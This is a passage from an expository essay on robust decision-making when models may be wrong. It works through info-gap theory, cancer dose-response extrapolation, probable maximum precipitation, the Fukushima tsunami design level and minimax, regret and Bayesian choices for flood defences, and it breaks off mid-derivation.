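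A single target for the detection error probability also fails to determine the class when there are several things to doubt. *Robust portfolio optimization with multi-factor stochastic volatility* (2019) uses separate parameters for an investor's doubts about share prices and about volatility. The probability falls as any of these parameters rises, but at different rates, so many combinations can meet a target of 10%. These combinations lead to different portfolios, because stronger doubts about share prices reduce the best exposure to shares, while stronger doubts about volatility increase the best exposure to volatility.

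A more basic problem for extrapolation is that the calculation assumes the pessimistic model, if true, was already true when the data arose. A departure that begins tomorrow has a detection error probability of 50% however large it is, so it passes any target below 50%, and the method puts no limit on its size. Hansen and Sargent themselves treat misspecification as something the decision maker cannot learn about, because future departures may differ from past ones. A target of 10% is thus a reasonable convention for how much to doubt a model of a stable process, but it doesn't estimate how far the process could move.

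### Weighting models by their likelihood

A boundary treats a model just inside the class as fully possible and one just outside it as impossible. Cohen (2017), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, instead penalises models according to how badly they fit. Let $\alpha(Q)$ be the difference in log-likelihood between model $Q$ and the best-fitting model in a chosen family $\mathcal Q$. For independent observations, the penalised worst case of a quantity $\varphi(X)$ is

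$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\left\{E_Q[\varphi(X)]-\left(\frac{\alpha(Q)}{k}\right)^{\gamma}\right\}.$$

A larger $k$ means more aversion to uncertainty. If $\gamma$ is infinite, Cohen's formula applies no penalty to models with $\alpha(Q)\le k$ and excludes all others. With $k=2$ and 100 observations, the worst-case mean is then about 0.2 standard deviations above the sample mean, close to the upper end of an ordinary 95% interval.

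With $\gamma=1$, the penalty can be too weak even for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a high mean. The resulting gain grows in proportion to the variance, while the penalty for the wrong variance grows only with its logarithm, so the worst-case mean is infinite. With 100 observations and $k=2$, absurd solutions score better than the sensible one once the standard deviation is about 150 times the observed value.

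Cohen therefore excludes models whose $\alpha(Q)$ exceeds a cut-off of $N^\delta$, where $N$ is the number of observations and $\delta$ is a constant. He calls the result regular if the worst case is finite and lies strictly inside the cut-off. A slightly different cut-off would then give the same answer. If the worst case lies on the cut-off, the bound depends on the analyst's choice of cut-off. This check is worth making with any method that truncates a class.

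A regular result still depends on the family $\mathcal Q$. Models that agree on the observed data have the same likelihood and so receive the same penalty, which means that the worst one the analyst included in the family determines the bound. Cohen quotes a textbook by Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch, who were reluctant even to plot quantiles as high as 99.99% because confidence intervals for them rely on assumptions that are "unverifiable in practice".

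### Past variation and hidden data

Rambachan and Roth's method sets the size by comparison with earlier violations. Similarly, researchers in other fields who worry that an unmeasured variable is distorting a regression sometimes assume that its influence is related to that of the variables they measured. Armstrong also discusses placebo estimates. Suppose pupils with at least 60 marks receive a scholarship, and a researcher estimates the jump in later earnings at 60, then at 45, 50 and other marks where nothing changed. If the jump at 60 is larger than nearly all the others, this is evidence that the scholarship has an effect, provided that the school might equally well have put the cut-off at any of those marks. Without such an assumption, large placebo jumps can show that the method is unreliable, but small ones don't limit its error at 60.

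Analysts can also hide the most extreme or most recent data, compute the bound from the rest, and check whether it would have held. Consider again the curve whose second derivative rises steadily from 0.05 at 0 to 0.25 at 10, where it reaches a height of 20. If the analyst hides everything above 5, the visible part ends at a height of 12.7 with a slope of 1. The three assumptions then give these predictions at 10, where the true height is 20.0:

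| Assumption | Predicted height at 10 |
|---|---|
| Slope stays within its observed limits | 15.2 to 17.7 |
| Second derivative stays within its observed limits | 18.3 to 19.6 |
| Third derivative stays within its observed limits | 20.0 |

The first two classes fail because they include the hidden part only if the analyst raises the upper limit on the slope by a factor of 1.46 in the first class and the upper limit on the second derivative by a factor of 1.22 in the second. Applying the same factors to the limits estimated from the full data raises the first class's upper bound at 15 from 30.0 to 34.6 and the second's from 33.1 to 33.8. Both bounds now exceed 33.5, the height the curve reaches if its third derivative stays constant. The third-order assumption passes the test perfectly, but it could still be wrong beyond 10.

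A series of successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a bound holds in 20 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The trials may be easier than the real problem too. Hiding the largest 20 of 200 losses tests extrapolation from the top tenth of losses to about the 1-in-200 level, whereas the decision may depend on the 1-in-10,000 level. (The analyst should also record that 20 losses exceeded the cut-off. Otherwise the tail will seem to end there and the test will be unfair to the method.)

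Unlike a random split, hiding recent data tests whether the bound would have held through the changes that happened. It can't test the bound against changes that have never happened, or reveal a second source of large losses that the sample missed.

### Expert judgement

Experts may know about the mechanism behind the records as well as the records themselves. For the Danish contract, one could ask a fire engineer how many insured plants are worth more than 200 million kroner and how often such plants burn down. If the answers imply at most one such fire per 1,000 losses, these fires contribute at most 0.15 million kroner to the expected payout per loss.

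It is much harder to judge whether a KL radius of 0.05 is reasonable. Armstrong observes that a limit on the share of contaminated observations has a clear meaning, while limits on other statistical distances can be harder to interpret. He explains that in one common econometric model, a small limit on an f-divergence allows larger violations of the conditions with larger variances, which may not match what economists believe about those conditions. It therefore seems better to ask experts about frequencies, costs and physical limits, and calculate the radius from their answers.

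An expert's limit has no confidence level, and different experts will give different limits. If they formed their opinions from the same records the analyst has, they may know no more about the unobserved region than the analyst does.

### Reporting the breakdown value

The analyst can start from a conclusion, rather than a chosen size, and find how large the class can get before the conclusion stops holding. This size is the breakdown value. Suppose the estimated effect of a policy is 2.0, and the largest earlier change in the gap between the groups was 0.5. If later changes can be up to $\bar M$ times as large, the effect in the first period is at least $2.0-0.5\bar M$. This bound is positive as long as $\bar M$ is below 4, so 4 is the breakdown value for the conclusion that the effect is positive.

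That calculation ignores sampling error. With a standard error of 0.3, and treating the 0.5 as known, the 95% honest interval excludes zero only up to a multiple of about 3. The breakdown value also depends on the period. By the third period after the policy, three violations could have accumulated, so an estimate of 2.0 would have a breakdown value of only 1.33 even without sampling error.

Readers who disagree about the right size can each compare the breakdown value with their own limit. But they still have to judge whether a violation four times the largest earlier one is plausible, and the data do not settle that. Breakdown values from different kinds of class are also not comparable. Suppose a regulator will accept a plant if the yearly probability of an accident is below 1%, and the baseline model gives 0.1%. The approval breaks down at a radius of 0.014 for KL divergence and 0.078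 for Rényi divergence of order 2. The second radius is larger only because the divergence is different, not because the plant is safer.

### The info-gap dispute

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory ranks actions by a breakdown value. The decision maker has an estimate $\hat u$ of an unknown quantity $u$ and a family of regions $U(\alpha,\hat u)$ that grow around the estimate as $\alpha$ increases. A decision $d$ gives a reward $r(d,u)$, and the decision maker requires at least $r^*$. The robustness of the decision is the largest region in which it always meets the requirement:

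$$\hat\alpha(d)=\max\{\alpha\ge0:\ r(d,u)\ge r^*\ \text{for all }u\in U(\alpha,\hat u)\}.$$

Given the requirement, the decision maker prefers the action with the highest robustness, without having to assign probabilities or say how wrong the estimate could be.

Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* attacks the theory on two grounds. The first is that its advocates recommend it for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet it measures robustness outwards from that estimate. Suppose a reservoir's yearly inflow could be anywhere from 0 to 200 units and the estimate is 50. Plan A works for inflows between 40 and 60, and plan B for inflows between 45 and 200. Plan A has a robustness of 10 and plan B of 5, so the theory ranks A above B, although B works over most of the possible range. With an estimate of 100, plan A would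 fail at the estimate and plan B would have a robustness of 55. Sniedovich calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory" because it is supposed to turn a poor estimate into a reliable decision.

His other criticism is that the theory is Wald's maximin under another name. In the maximin version, the decision maker chooses both $d$ and $\alpha$, and an opponent then chooses $u$ from $U(\alpha,\hat u)$. The payoff is $\alpha$ if the reward is at least $r^*$ and zero otherwise. The guaranteed payoff is therefore $\alpha$ if every $u$ in the region gives a reward of at least $r^*$, and zero if any does not, so the best $\alpha$ for a given decision is its robustness $\hat\alpha(d)$.

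Info-gap theory can be defended as useful when the size of the possible error, the "horizon of uncertainty", is unknown, because the usual maximin calculation requires the decision maker to fix that size first. In passages that Sniedovich quotes, Ben-Haim goes further and calls the theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty" because it models uncertainty as a gap in information rather than as a probability. That claim is too strong, since maximin doesn't need probabilities either.

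Defenders also argue that the two analyses can lead to different decisions, which is true if maximin means the usual calculation with a fixed region. Suppose that within a distance $h$ of the estimate, the worst reward is $10-0.5h$ for one action and $8-0.2h$ for another. Maximin with $h=5$ favours the first action, 7.5 to 7.0. Requiring a reward of at least 4 favours the second, which meets the requirement up to $h=20$, while the first meets it only up to $h=12$. This is compatible with Sniedovich's proof, because the maximin problem in that proof lets the decision maker also choose the size of the region. In practice, the choice between the analyses depends on whether a value of $h$ or a minimum acceptable reward is easier to defend.

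The equivalence with maximin is therefore no reason to avoid the method, but the objection about poor estimates is serious. It can be answered where the estimate is reasonably good. In *Tests of the Mean with Distributional Uncertainty*, Ben-Haim starts from the distribution that a standard statistical test assumes and asks how far the true one can depart from it before the test becomes unreliable. If the normal distribution describes the measurements fairly well, it is useful to know how robust the test is near that distribution. If the estimate is close to a guess, as with the reservoir, the decision maker should at least repeat the calculation from several other estimates and check whether the ranking of the plans changes. The same precaution applies to any neighbourhood of a fitted model, because its radius measures distance from a baseline that may be badly wrong in the tail.

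## Finding what the class leaves out

A larger radius does not help if it adds the wrong models to the class. For example, no tail in the convex class has the hidden hump, whatever height and slope the analyst allows at the threshold. Omissions like this are easier to study where people relied on an upper limit for years and then learned that it was too low, as happened with cancer risks, rainfall and tsunami heights.

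### Cancer risk at low doses

Regulators want to know the cancer risk from small amounts of a chemical in air, food or water. Animal experiments of a practical size cannot detect the small risks from such low doses, so laboratories use doses close to the toxic level. Lin, Gold and Freedman (1995), in *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance*, describe the standard American design. For each sex of mice and rats, 50 animals receive the highest dose they can tolerate, 50 receive half of it and 50 receive none. The top dose is typically orders of magnitude above the exposures that concern the public.

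The analyst then fits a curve and reads off the risk at low doses. A common choice is the one-hit formula,

$$P(\text{cancer})=p_0+(1-p_0)\left(1-e^{-bD}\right),$$

where $D$ is the dose, $p_0$ the background rate and $b$ the potency. When $D$ is small, the extra risk is almost exactly proportional to the dose, so the curve is a straight line there. Many analysts treated this line as an upper limit because they expected the true curve to be straight or to bend upwards, as it would if the body could repair small amounts of damage. Their class left out curves that rise steeply at first and then level off.

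Bailar, Crouch and colleagues (1988), in *One‐Hit Models of Carcinogenesis*, tested this expectation on 1,212 experiments with 308 chemicals, each with exactly three usable doses. They divided the results by chemical, species, sex and cancer site, which gave 8,432 combinations. For each, they fitted the formula to only the zero and top doses and compared its prediction for the middle dose with the tumours observed there.

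Suppose no control animals develop tumours and 60% of those on the top dose do. The formula predicts 37% at half the top dose. If 25 of the 50 animals in the middle group have tumours, the curve is steeper at the lower end than the formula allows, and a fit to the middle group gives a potency 1.5 times as high as a fit to the top group. Chance would occasionally produce such a result in a single experiment, but across the whole set Bailar and colleagues found both underestimates and overestimates at the middle dose substantially more often than chance would explain. They concluded that the formula is not conservative in a high percentage of animal experiments.

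The middle dose is still very high, and Bailar and colleagues said they could not tell whether the underestimates continue at lower doses. The formula might even be conservative at low enough doses. But its slope comes from the high-dose groups, and if the true curve has already begun to level off there, the line is too shallow at all lower doses.

This happened with vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer in people. Finkel reports in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* that a straight line fitted to the control group and the groups exposed to 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million gave a potency nine times lower than a line fitted to eight groups at 200 parts per million or less. An enzyme turns vinyl chloride into the substance that causes the cancer, and at high concentrations the enzyme works at full capacity.

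A simple model shows how large the error can be. Let $K$ be the concentration at which the enzyme works at half capacity, so that the amount of harmful substance is proportional to $D/(K+D)$. Each unit of vinyl chloride then produces an amount proportional to $1/K$ at very low doses but only $1/(K+D)$ at the test dose. The formula underestimates the low-dose potency by a factor of

$$\frac{1/K}{1/(K+D)}=1+\frac{D}{K}.$$

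A ninefold error requires a test dose of eight times $K$. Half that dose would then produce 90% as much of the harmful substance as the full dose. A middle group with nearly as many tumours as the top group is therefore a warning, and an analyst who fits only the zero and top doses will miss it.

Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, found a similar error seven years before Bailar's study. They put a single dose of DMBA, a carcinogen, on the skin of mice and later treated the skin with a chemical that promotes tumours. A dose of 10 micrograms produced a third as many tumours as 300 micrograms. A straight line from the higher dose down to zero would have predicted a thirtieth, which is ten times too low. Perhaps even 10 micrograms affected nearly all the cells available, or the higher doses killed many of the cells they had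 affected.

Before the second treatment, the curve bent the other way. Among mice given DMBA at eight weeks of age, none of those given 10 or 30 micrograms had tumours before week 31, but a quarter to a third of those given 100 or 300 micrograms did. A straight line could therefore be too low or too high for the same doses of the same chemical, depending on what happened to the mice afterwards. Stenbäck and colleagues limited their warning to single large doses, and thought a straight line might be reasonable for continuous exposure at non-toxic levels.

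A counterargument is that the estimated risk of some chemicals was too high. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, in *Resources*, reports that all the reassessments proposed up to then had lowered the estimates, generally by about a factor of ten, including those for arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride. Finkel adds that some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people may not have, so the human risk from them could be zero. These are good reasons to think the usual estimate is often too high, but an upper limit has to hold for vinyl chloride too. Bailar and Bailer, in *Risk Assessment—the Mother of All Uncertainties*, accept that the standard assumptions may often protect the public somewhat more than the formal estimates indicate, but warn that they can also be seriously wrong in the other direction.

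### Probable maximum precipitation

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants to survive the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", or PMP. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) traces this standard to the assumption that rainfall has a physical limit. The country has 50 nuclear plants and more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people.

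Hydrologists traditionally estimate the limit from the largest storms on record. They scale up each storm's rainfall to match the moistest air the region could supply, and move the storm to other places where it could plausibly have occurred. If a storm dropped 500 mm from air holding 60 mm of water, and the region's air can hold 75 mm, the scaled figure is 625 mm. The class consists of recorded storms with more moisture and in new locations. It leaves out any storm that would turn moisture into rain more efficiently than those on record, and hydrologists who use it assume that the climate stays the same.

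Storms have exceeded some PMP estimates, so those estimates were not the physical limits they were claimed to be, even if no dam failed. The National Academies still regard PMP as a successful engineering standard, because floods beyond the design criteria have rarely caused failures. These points are consistent because an estimate can provide a large safety margin without being a maximum.

The National Academies now recommend defining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a stated period of the climate. They propose to improve the existing methods first and then estimate the probabilities by simulating many storms. An occasional exceedance no longer contradicts the definition. If the yearly probability were 1 in 100,000 at each of 16,000 dams, we would expect 0.16 exceedances a year, or about one every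 six years nationwide.

The new definition removes the assumption of a limit, but it still requires estimating a probability far lower than the rainfall records can confirm. Simulated storms should help because they can be more varied than recorded ones. However, they all come from the same atmospheric models, so an error in how those models produce heavy rain would affect them all.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had resumed work on PMP before the National Academies published their report. In *Modernizing NOAA's extreme precipitation guidance for high-hazard infrastructure in a changing climate*, presented at a conference in January 2024, Mahoney, Bytheway and colleagues (2024) said that support from Congress had renewed the agency's ability to produce updated estimates for practical use.

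### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The original tsunami defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant allowed for a water level of 3.122 metres. This figure came from the tsunami caused by the 1960 earthquake in Chile, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, raised the level to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). On 11 March 2011, the water reached roughly 14 to 15 metres around the main buildings, flooded the site and cut off the power.

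In the 2002 method, the analyst took each earthquake source on a list, varied the details of the fault, calculated the resulting waves and kept the highest water level. This worst-case calculation can be no better than the list. The engineers had no records of past tsunamis that began in the sea off Fukushima, so they had no model of a wave source there. In effect, they assumed that a stretch of the fault without recorded tsunamis could not produce them, much as Sniedovich's planner would have treated scenario 5 as impossible by leaving it out.

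The earthquakes on the list were also too small. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the design earthquake's magnitude was "grossly underestimated". The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of about 9 and ruptured several sections of the fault together. In a later edition, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledges that the tsunami was higher than any previously assumed, and that its engineers faced criticism for their part in the 2002 method.

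### An audit of the class

To find what a class leaves out, the analyst has to examine what all its members have in common. Trying more values of what already varies is not enough. Varying the fault's angle more finely would not have added a missing source, and testing more potencies would not have made a one-hit curve level off sooner. The table lists shared features to check, each with a case where it caused trouble or could.

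| What every member shares | Example |
|---|---|
| Support: no outcome lies beyond some limit | Rainfall never exceeds the PMP |
| Shape: curves or tails bend only in certain ways | Cancer risk never levels off at high doses |
| Independence: failures or exposures do not affect one another | Backup power systems fail separately |
| Stability: the process stays the same over time | Old storms represent the future climate |
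| List of events: nothing happens that is not on it | No tsunami begins off Fukushima |

The analyst next drops one assumption at a time, keeps the others and recomputes the bound. Suppose a plant has two backup power systems and each fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in 1 emergency in 10,000. Doubling each failure rate raises this to 4 in 10,000. Keeping the 1% rates but dropping independence raises the worst case to 1 in 100, because the two systems could always fail together. The analyst should therefore spend more effort on checking whether the failures are independent than on measuring the 1% more precisely.

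Dropping an assumption sometimes makes the bound useless, in which case trying a weaker assumption is better than having none. An analyst who doubts that a tail is convex may still be sure that its density never rises. In Bai and colleagues' tests, that assumption alone cut the average bound by more than half.

Dropping assumptions one at a time can also miss a problem that appears only when two assumptions fail together. If both failure rates rise to 10% but the systems remain independent, they fail together in 1% of emergencies. Dropping independence alone also gives 1%. With both changes, the systems could fail together in 10% of emergencies, a thousand times the original figure. Pairs of assumptions are worth testing together when one event could break both.

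For each assumption, the analyst should then look for a known mechanism that would violate it. Arithmetic can show that independence matters, but only someone who knows the building can point out that one flood could reach both the generators and the batteries. According to ICSF's account of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inquiry, Fukushima's generators and battery rooms both lacked protection. Similarly, a chemist who knows that an enzyme activates a substance has reason to expect the cancer risk to level off.

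A pattern in the data is weaker evidence without such a mechanism. *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship* reports simulations in which the toxic share of fine particles differed between cities with low and high pollution. Some of the resulting curves looked steeper at low exposures, so a change in the mix of particles can resemble a feature of the body's response.

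The analyst should also keep a record of past surprises, including revisions made before anything went wrong. The assumed water level at Fukushima had already risen by a factor of about 1.8 between 1966 and 2002. That makes another increase by the same factor, to about 10 metres, easy to imagine, though it doesn't prove that the 2002 figure was too low. The record should include the bounds that held too, or every method will look unreliable.

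#### Low-dose cancer risk as an example

Regulators usually start from an upper confidence limit on the potency, which allows for chance in the animal experiment. If 2 of 50 rodents develop tumours, the best estimate of the risk is 4%, but a true risk of 10% would not be surprising. Finkel discusses two experiments that were identical except for a single tumour. The best estimate of the risk at a low dose differed between them by a factor of 174, while the upper limit differed by only 25%. The limit is therefore a sensible way to deal with sampling error, but it still depends on the curve's shape and on everything else in the calculation.

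An audit of those other assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk does not level off at high doses | Vinyl chloride saturates an enzyme | Risk about 9 times higher in that case |
| Risks from separate exposures add up | Asbestos workers who smoked had more cancer than the sum implies | Over 3 times higher |
| People are no more sensitive than the most sensitive rodents tested | Even mice and rats often differ | Higher by an unknown amount |
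| Tumours in rodents imply a risk to people | A protein may exist only in male rats | Possibly no risk at all |
| The estimate of human exposure is right | Experts have disagreed widely | Large, in either direction |

The effects come from different chemicals, so the analyst shouldn't multiply them together to get a new worst case. They do show what to check about the chemical at hand. If an enzyme has to activate that chemical, the analyst should recompute the slope under a saturating curve and ask for an experiment with lower doses.

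The assumption about species is harder to test. Regulators often choose the most sensitive group of animals, but Finkel points out that they usually have only four groups, male and female mice and rats. The most sensitive of these can still be less sensitive than people. Lin and colleagues found that 76% of 297 chemicals had the same classification in female mice as in female rats. In their simulations, true agreement anywhere between 20% and 100% could produce an observed agreement of about 75%. Animal experiments therefore leave it uncertain how well results in one rodent species predict results in the other, let alone in people.

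Exposure may matter more than any of this. Bailar and Bailer describe four assessments of Tris, a flame retardant once used in children's sleepwear, made within about three weeks by experts who were in frequent contact and used the same databases. Their estimates of the added lifetime risk of kidney cancer per million children were 17,000, 180, 52 and at least 7. The experts put the possible error in each estimate at around a factor of ten. They differed mainly in how they estimated exposure and used it to calculate the risk, so a better dose-response curve would have done little to resolve the disagreement.

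An audit should look for corrections in both directions. Finkel describes a copper smelter in Tacoma, where the Environmental Protection Agency cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks by about a factor of four. The agency also found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other sources by about a factor of two. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people would breathe them, and the net effect on the estimated risk was close to zero. An analyst who stopped after the first correction would have called the original estimate far too cautious.

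The assumption to name beside the bound for Tris is therefore the one about exposure. For vinyl chloride, it is the shape of the curve, at least among the assumptions whose effects have been measured. The two cases call for different research, but a regulator who sees only "upper limit" cannot tell them apart.

### What people knew at the time

The missing earthquake source is easy to name now, but before 2011 engineers had many other doubts to consider, most of which came to nothing. A fair assessment has to rely on what people had written down before the event.

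At Fukushima, the gap in the list was visible in 2002, because the engineers knew they lacked tsunami records from that part of the sea. At about the same time, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published an evaluation that allowed for a large tsunami earthquake anywhere along the offshore trench. There was also historical evidence of the Jogan tsunami, which struck the coast in 869. According to a TEPCO timeline, the company asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to consider both.

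However, TEPCO surveyed the coast for sediment from the Jogan tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. This is evidence that the water did not reach that area, but it is weaker than the evidence a deposit would have given that it did, because erosion and building can remove sediment.

TEPCO also had higher estimates. According to a Greenpeace report, *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons of Fukushima"), the company told the nuclear regulator in March 2011, only days before the disaster, that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres, against a design level of 5.7. ICSF says TEPCO took no interim measures in response to its increased estimates, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

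It would be unfair to blame the engineers for not predicting the event of 2011, since nobody knew when the next large tsunami would come and few expected a magnitude 9 earthquake on that trench. But they could have calculated the tsunami that an earthquake in the gap would cause. It was nearly twice the design level, and they could have found this without knowing the true magnitude. Synolakis and Kânoğlu go further and argue that the accident was preventable.

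The other two cases also look less obvious in places. By 1981, Stenbäck and colleagues had shown that a straight line could underestimate a low-dose risk tenfold, so later analysts had a published reason to doubt the upper limit. They did not yet know how common the problem was across chemicals, which Bailar and colleagues set out to measure. Hydrologists estimating PMP knew that their storm records were short, but could not know which region would have the next exceptional storm.

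Analysts can avoid much of this argument by dating the audit and filing it with the bound. They should record which assumptions they doubted, how much each affected the result, and what evidence would change their minds. If one of twenty doubted assumptions later fails, reviewers can also see the nineteen that held. If the failed assumption is not on the list, they can ask whether anyone had proposed it at the time.

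Somebody also has to be free to act on the audit. INPO, an association of American nuclear operators, stressed "challenging assumptions" in its 2012 report on the Fukushima accident, and thought this habit might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami and keep the reactor cores cool (International House of Japan, 2026). Before the accident, people had already questioned the missing source and calculated a higher wave, but the defences stayed as they were.

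## Turning a bound into a decision

Suppose a town council has to choose between three flood defences. Its engineers have three models of the river, all of which fit the records. They calculate the expected loss, meaning building costs plus flood damage in millions, for each defence under each model:

| Defence | Calm model | Wet model | Extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low bank | 1 | 20 | 400 |
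| B: wall | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| C: higher wall with floodgates | 15 | 17 | 18 |

The restricted worst case of each defence is the largest number in its row. Several reasonable rules for choosing from this table lead to different defences.

### Minimax loss, minimax regret and averaging

The minimax rule used so far picks the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Minimax regret instead compares each loss with the lowest one available under the same model:

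$$R(a,P)=E_P[L(a,X)]-\min_{a'}E_P[L(a',X)].$$

A defence's regret under a model is its loss minus the lowest loss any defence has under that model. Under the calm model the lowest loss is 1 and B's loss is 9, so B's regret is $9-1=8$. The rule is to choose the defence whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| Defence | Regret: calm | Regret: wet | Regret: extreme | Largest loss, first two models | Largest regret, first two models | Largest loss, all three | Largest regret, all three |
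|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 382 | 20 | **4** | 400 | 382 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 7 | **16** | 8 | 25 | **8** |
| C | 14 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 14 | **18** | 14 |

Including the extreme model changes the engineers' choice from B to C under minimax loss and from A to B under minimax regret.

A Bayesian would give each model a prior weight and choose the defence with the lowest average loss. With only the calm and wet models, and a weight of $w$ on the calm one, the average loss is $20-19w$ for A and $16-7w$ for B. When $w$ is above 1/3, A has the lower average, and it is also the minimax regret choice. When $w$ is below 1/3, the lower average belongs to B, the minimax loss choice. C is never the best choice, whatever the weights, because B has a lower loss under both models.

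With all three models, let $q$ be the weight on the extreme one and split the rest equally between the other two. The averages are

$$A:\ 10.5(1-q)+400q,\qquad B:\ 12.5(1-q)+25q,\qquad C:\ 16(1-q)+18q.$$

| Weight on the extreme model | Lowest average | Same choice as |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.53% | A | Neither minimax rule |
| 0.53% to 33.3% | B | Minimax regret |
| Above 33.3% | C | Minimax loss |

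These limits depend on the equal split. C can be the best choice with as little as 12.5% on the extreme model, if all the remaining weight is on the wet model. No split makes A best once the extreme model has more than 2.1%. A council that follows minimax loss therefore acts as though the extreme model were fairly likely, even if its engineers put the chance at one in a thousand.

With minimax regret, however, adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose an insurer offers the town an expensive policy, with which the town would lose 40 under the calm and wet models and 5 under the extreme one. The lowest loss under the extreme model is now 5, so the regret of B there rises from 7 to 20 and that of C from 0 to 13. The largest regrets are now 395 for A, 20 for B, 14 for C and 39 for the policy. C's is the smallest, so the council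 should switch from B to C without buying the policy. Minimax loss and averaging don't have this problem, because they score each defence separately.

### Between averaging and the worst case

The council could also start from its best weights and allow for some error in them. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, recommend this kind of compromise to statisticians whose models are only approximately right. They take the worst case over a KL neighbourhood of the statistician's beliefs, an approach they trace to Hansen and Sargent. The pessimistic distribution has a simple form. If $w_i$ is the original weight on model $i$ and $L_i$ the loss under it, the new weight is

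$$w_i^*\propto w_i\,e^{\lambda L_i},$$

where $\lambda$ increases with the radius. Suppose the council gives the extreme model a weight of 0.2% and the other two 49.9% each. The worst-case average losses are then:

| KL radius | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain averaging) | 11.3 | 12.5 | 16.0 | A |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 16.1 | B |
| 1 | 109 | 17.2 | 17.1 | C |
| No limit (minimax loss) | 400 | 25 | 18 | C |

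The choice changes from A to B at a radius of about 0.002, and from B to C at about 0.96. B is therefore a sensible choice over a wide range of radii, so the council does not need to know the exact value.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, find it puzzling that each action has its own pessimistic distribution. At a radius of 0.01, the extreme model has a weight of 1.1% in the calculation for A and 0.3% in the one for B. The river doesn't depend on which wall the council chooses, so these weights can't both be beliefs about the river. Robert and Rousseau accept that the calculation makes sense as a way to evaluate a given action, but find it hard to interpret as a way to propose a new one.

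It helps to compare two actions under the same distribution. Watson and Holmes do this by finding the worst case of the difference between the two actions' losses. At a radius of 0.01, B's average loss is at least 3.1 million below C's under every distribution in the neighbourhood, so the council can rule out C at that radius. Bounding each action's loss separately can hide such a result. For example, if one plan loses 10 under one model and 100 under another, and a second plan loses 12 and 101, their ranges overlap almost completely even though the first plan is better under both models.

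Robert and Rousseau's other objection concerns large data sets. Suppose the unknown is a mean, and the beliefs about it come from 100 observations. Within a KL radius of 0.05, the mean can then move by about 0.03 standard deviations of the data. With 10,000 observations, it can move by only 0.003 within the same radius. The decision will look robust even if the model is badly wrong, because the neighbourhood surrounds beliefs that are tightly concentrated around a possibly wrong value.

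Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, propose building the extra uncertainty into the model from the start and letting the data determine its size. This is attractive when the data are informative about the error. It does not help the council when an extreme model fits its records as well as the others do, because more records of the same kind would not change the models' weights.

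*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) also criticises research that starts from one model and surrounds it with a neighbourhood, because the models often make strong assumptions that the neighbourhoods relax only modestly. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, describe the opposite danger, that an analyst who allows for too many kinds of error may have little useful to say about the decision. The table shows both problems. A radius of 0.001 would leave the council with A, and an unlimited radius would make its weights irrelevant.

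#### Whether a change of decision matters

A bound that changes the preferred action may matter little. Watson and Holmes separate decision robustness, where the best action stays the same when the model changes, from loss robustness, where the expected loss of the chosen action stays about the same. They compared breast cancer screening schedules with different starting ages and intervals. Under their fitted model, the best schedule began at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. Small changes to the model made another schedule best, but the expected losses were so similar that the choice hardly mattered. The town has the opposite problem, since a small error in the weight on the extreme model greatly increases the expected loss from A.

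In Watson and Holmes's invented vaccination example, keeping current treatment had a slightly lower expected loss than a public vaccination programme, but its losses varied more. Within a very small KL neighbourhood of the model, vaccination had the lower worst-case expected loss. Watson and Holmes then reweighted the model at random many times and counted how often each action was best. Vaccination was best no more often than current treatment, even when the random changes were large. Someone who fears errors towards high losses would therefore vaccinate, while someone who expects errors in no particular direction would keep current treatment.

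### When to defer

Sometimes the decision maker can avoid extrapolating by handing a case to someone else. A conservative classifier is a program that does this when an input differs too much from its training examples.

Suppose an insurer trains a program to settle fire claims. Households made 90% of the training claims, shops 9.9% and factories 0.1%. The insurer then buys a business with more industrial customers and expects those shares to become 50%, 30% and 20%. On the training mix, the program's mistakes cost at most 1 unit per claim on average, but the insurer doesn't know how they are distributed among the three kinds of claim. A human assessor can handle any claim for $k=20$ units.

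Let $p(x)$ be the training probability of a claim of kind $x$, $q(x)$ its predicted probability, $c(x)$ the unknown cost of using the program on it, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the insurer does use the program. The expected cost of a new claim is

$$\sum_x q(x)\big[\pi(x)c(x)+(1-\pi(x))k\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_x p(x)c(x)\le 1,\quad c(x)\ge 0.$$

The insurer wants the rule $\pi$ with the smallest worst case over all costs that satisfy this limit. The part of the cost that comes from the program's mistakes can be rewritten as

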